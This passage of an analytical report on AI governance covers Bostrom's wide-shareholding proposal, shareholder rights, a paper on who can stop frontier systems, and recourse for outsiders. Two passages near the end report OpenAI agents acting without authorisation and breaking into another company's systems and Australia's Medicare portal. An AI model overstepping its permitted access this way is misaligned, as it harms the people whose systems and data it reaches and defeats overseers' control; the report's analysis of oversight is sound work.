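The founders would control every ordinary vote while receiving 1% of the profits. A foreign government that owned 1% of the company through class A shares would have less than 0.1% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the company's founders might not.

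#### What minority shareholders could do

Shareholders' rights would depend largely on where the company incorporated. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders can inspect some company records for a proper purpose and sue directors on the company's behalf. They can also challenge unfair deals with a controlling shareholder, though a 2025 law made this harder by protecting most such deals if either an independent committee or the other shareholders approve them.

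Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could also sue a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally defined public mission, for neglecting that mission. In a listed Delaware company, shares worth $2 million are enough to bring such a suit, and even a poor state could afford them. Winning would be difficult because directors mainly have to show that their decision was informed, disinterested and one a sensible person could approve. Texas lets listed companies require a 3% stake before shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. In a company valued at $2 trillion, that stake would be worth $60 billion, more than the annual output of most African countries.

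None of these rights protects investors well against the host government. Bostrom wants the government to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. But in 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. American officials also review foreign investments in sensitive technology. An investor can often avoid review by keeping its stake small and giving up any board seat or access to technical secrets, but it would then have a share of the profits and very little influence. Bostrom also suggests placing data centres abroad as security, but this has the same problems as the chip deposits that Patell and Guest discuss.

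#### Whether shares would give a poor country a voice

Suppose a country of 30 million people invests $1 billion in a company worth $2 trillion. It gets 0.05% of the shares. If the company's value rises tenfold, the stake is worth $10 billion, or about $333 per person. This could be a useful hedge, because the shares would gain value if AGI took many of the country's jobs. But the government would have to find the $1 billion, possibly by cutting health spending or borrowing.

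The country's vote would almost never matter by itself. Fifty countries with the same stake would together have 2.5%, which might be enough to draw attention to a proposal or tip a close vote. Bostrom suggests that charities and religious organisations could also invest on behalf of people who can't, though these organisations might not vote as those people wish.

Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would still be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and 0.96 for a project owned only by Americans, in equal shares. This is a reasonable comparison of how profits might be spread, at least before taxes. It is less convincing as a comparison of influence, because a thousand small shareholders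 who together hold 30% of the votes can't outvote one who holds 70%.

### Who can stop a frontier system

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) argues that controlling a dangerous system requires an identifiable person who can detect a problem, challenge the decision, and stop the system in time, and who has something to lose by not acting. The paper concludes that outside evaluators can currently inspect systems and warn of problems but can't stop a system.

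They compare Anthropic's planned evaluators with bank supervisors. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, and a supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning and finally to an order. Anthropic's promise of employee-level access includes none of these protections. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That much money gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

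Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps. Each company would first publish the names of the people who can stop a system, how long the system took to build, and how long independent experts took to check it. A contract would then give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions. Finally, governments would make the arrangement law. The first step is attractive because a company can take it alone without slowing down. The contract would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, but that condition wouldn't help in the example of the four laboratories, because D's refusal would still keep C from joining. A contract that made rivals delay training could also face an antitrust challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company might withdraw when a stop became expensive, and that lasting supervision needs a law.

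They also want investors to demand answers from companies and refuse to hold those that don't respond. This would work best when a company is raising new money, because when a pension fund sells existing shares, another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. Investors may not want a stop either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and a long pause would leave it paying for chips it couldn't fully use.

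For now, the power to stop a frontier system lies mainly with the company's leaders and its host government. Anthropic's six-week delay and the American export controls of June 2026 show that both can use it, though no agreement obliges either to. The power is also useless if nobody notices the problem. OpenAI engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, after the agents had broken into another company's systems.

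Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit from the record-keeping they recommend. This doesn't undermine their point about evaluators, because anyone can check it against the companies' own promises.

### People who are neither members nor shareholders

An OpenAI agent broke into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI is one of the companies planning a standards authority that would define how developers report such incidents. The patients who use the portal have no seat on that authority. Under Delaware law, only shareholders could sue OpenAI for neglecting its public mission, and most of these patients own no shares in it.

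On 4 December, leading developers endorsed ten principles at an event held by King Charles. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles call for the benefits and burdens of AI to be shared fairly, according to *King Charles unveiling 'human-centered' AI principles with tech giants* (2026). They also hold those who develop or deploy AI responsible for foreseeable harms, in proportion to their role. But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles aren't designed to shape regulation, so a harmed patient, for example, can't use them to claim compensation.

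Outsiders mostly depend on courts and their own governments. People harmed by an AI system can sue under ordinary law, and a government can bar a company from selling its products until the company reports incidents properly. The government of a large, rich market has some leverage because losing that market would hurt the company. A poor country might lose more from being cut off than the company would. A citizens' assembly could let that country's people state their views, but the companies would still decide whether to take them into account.
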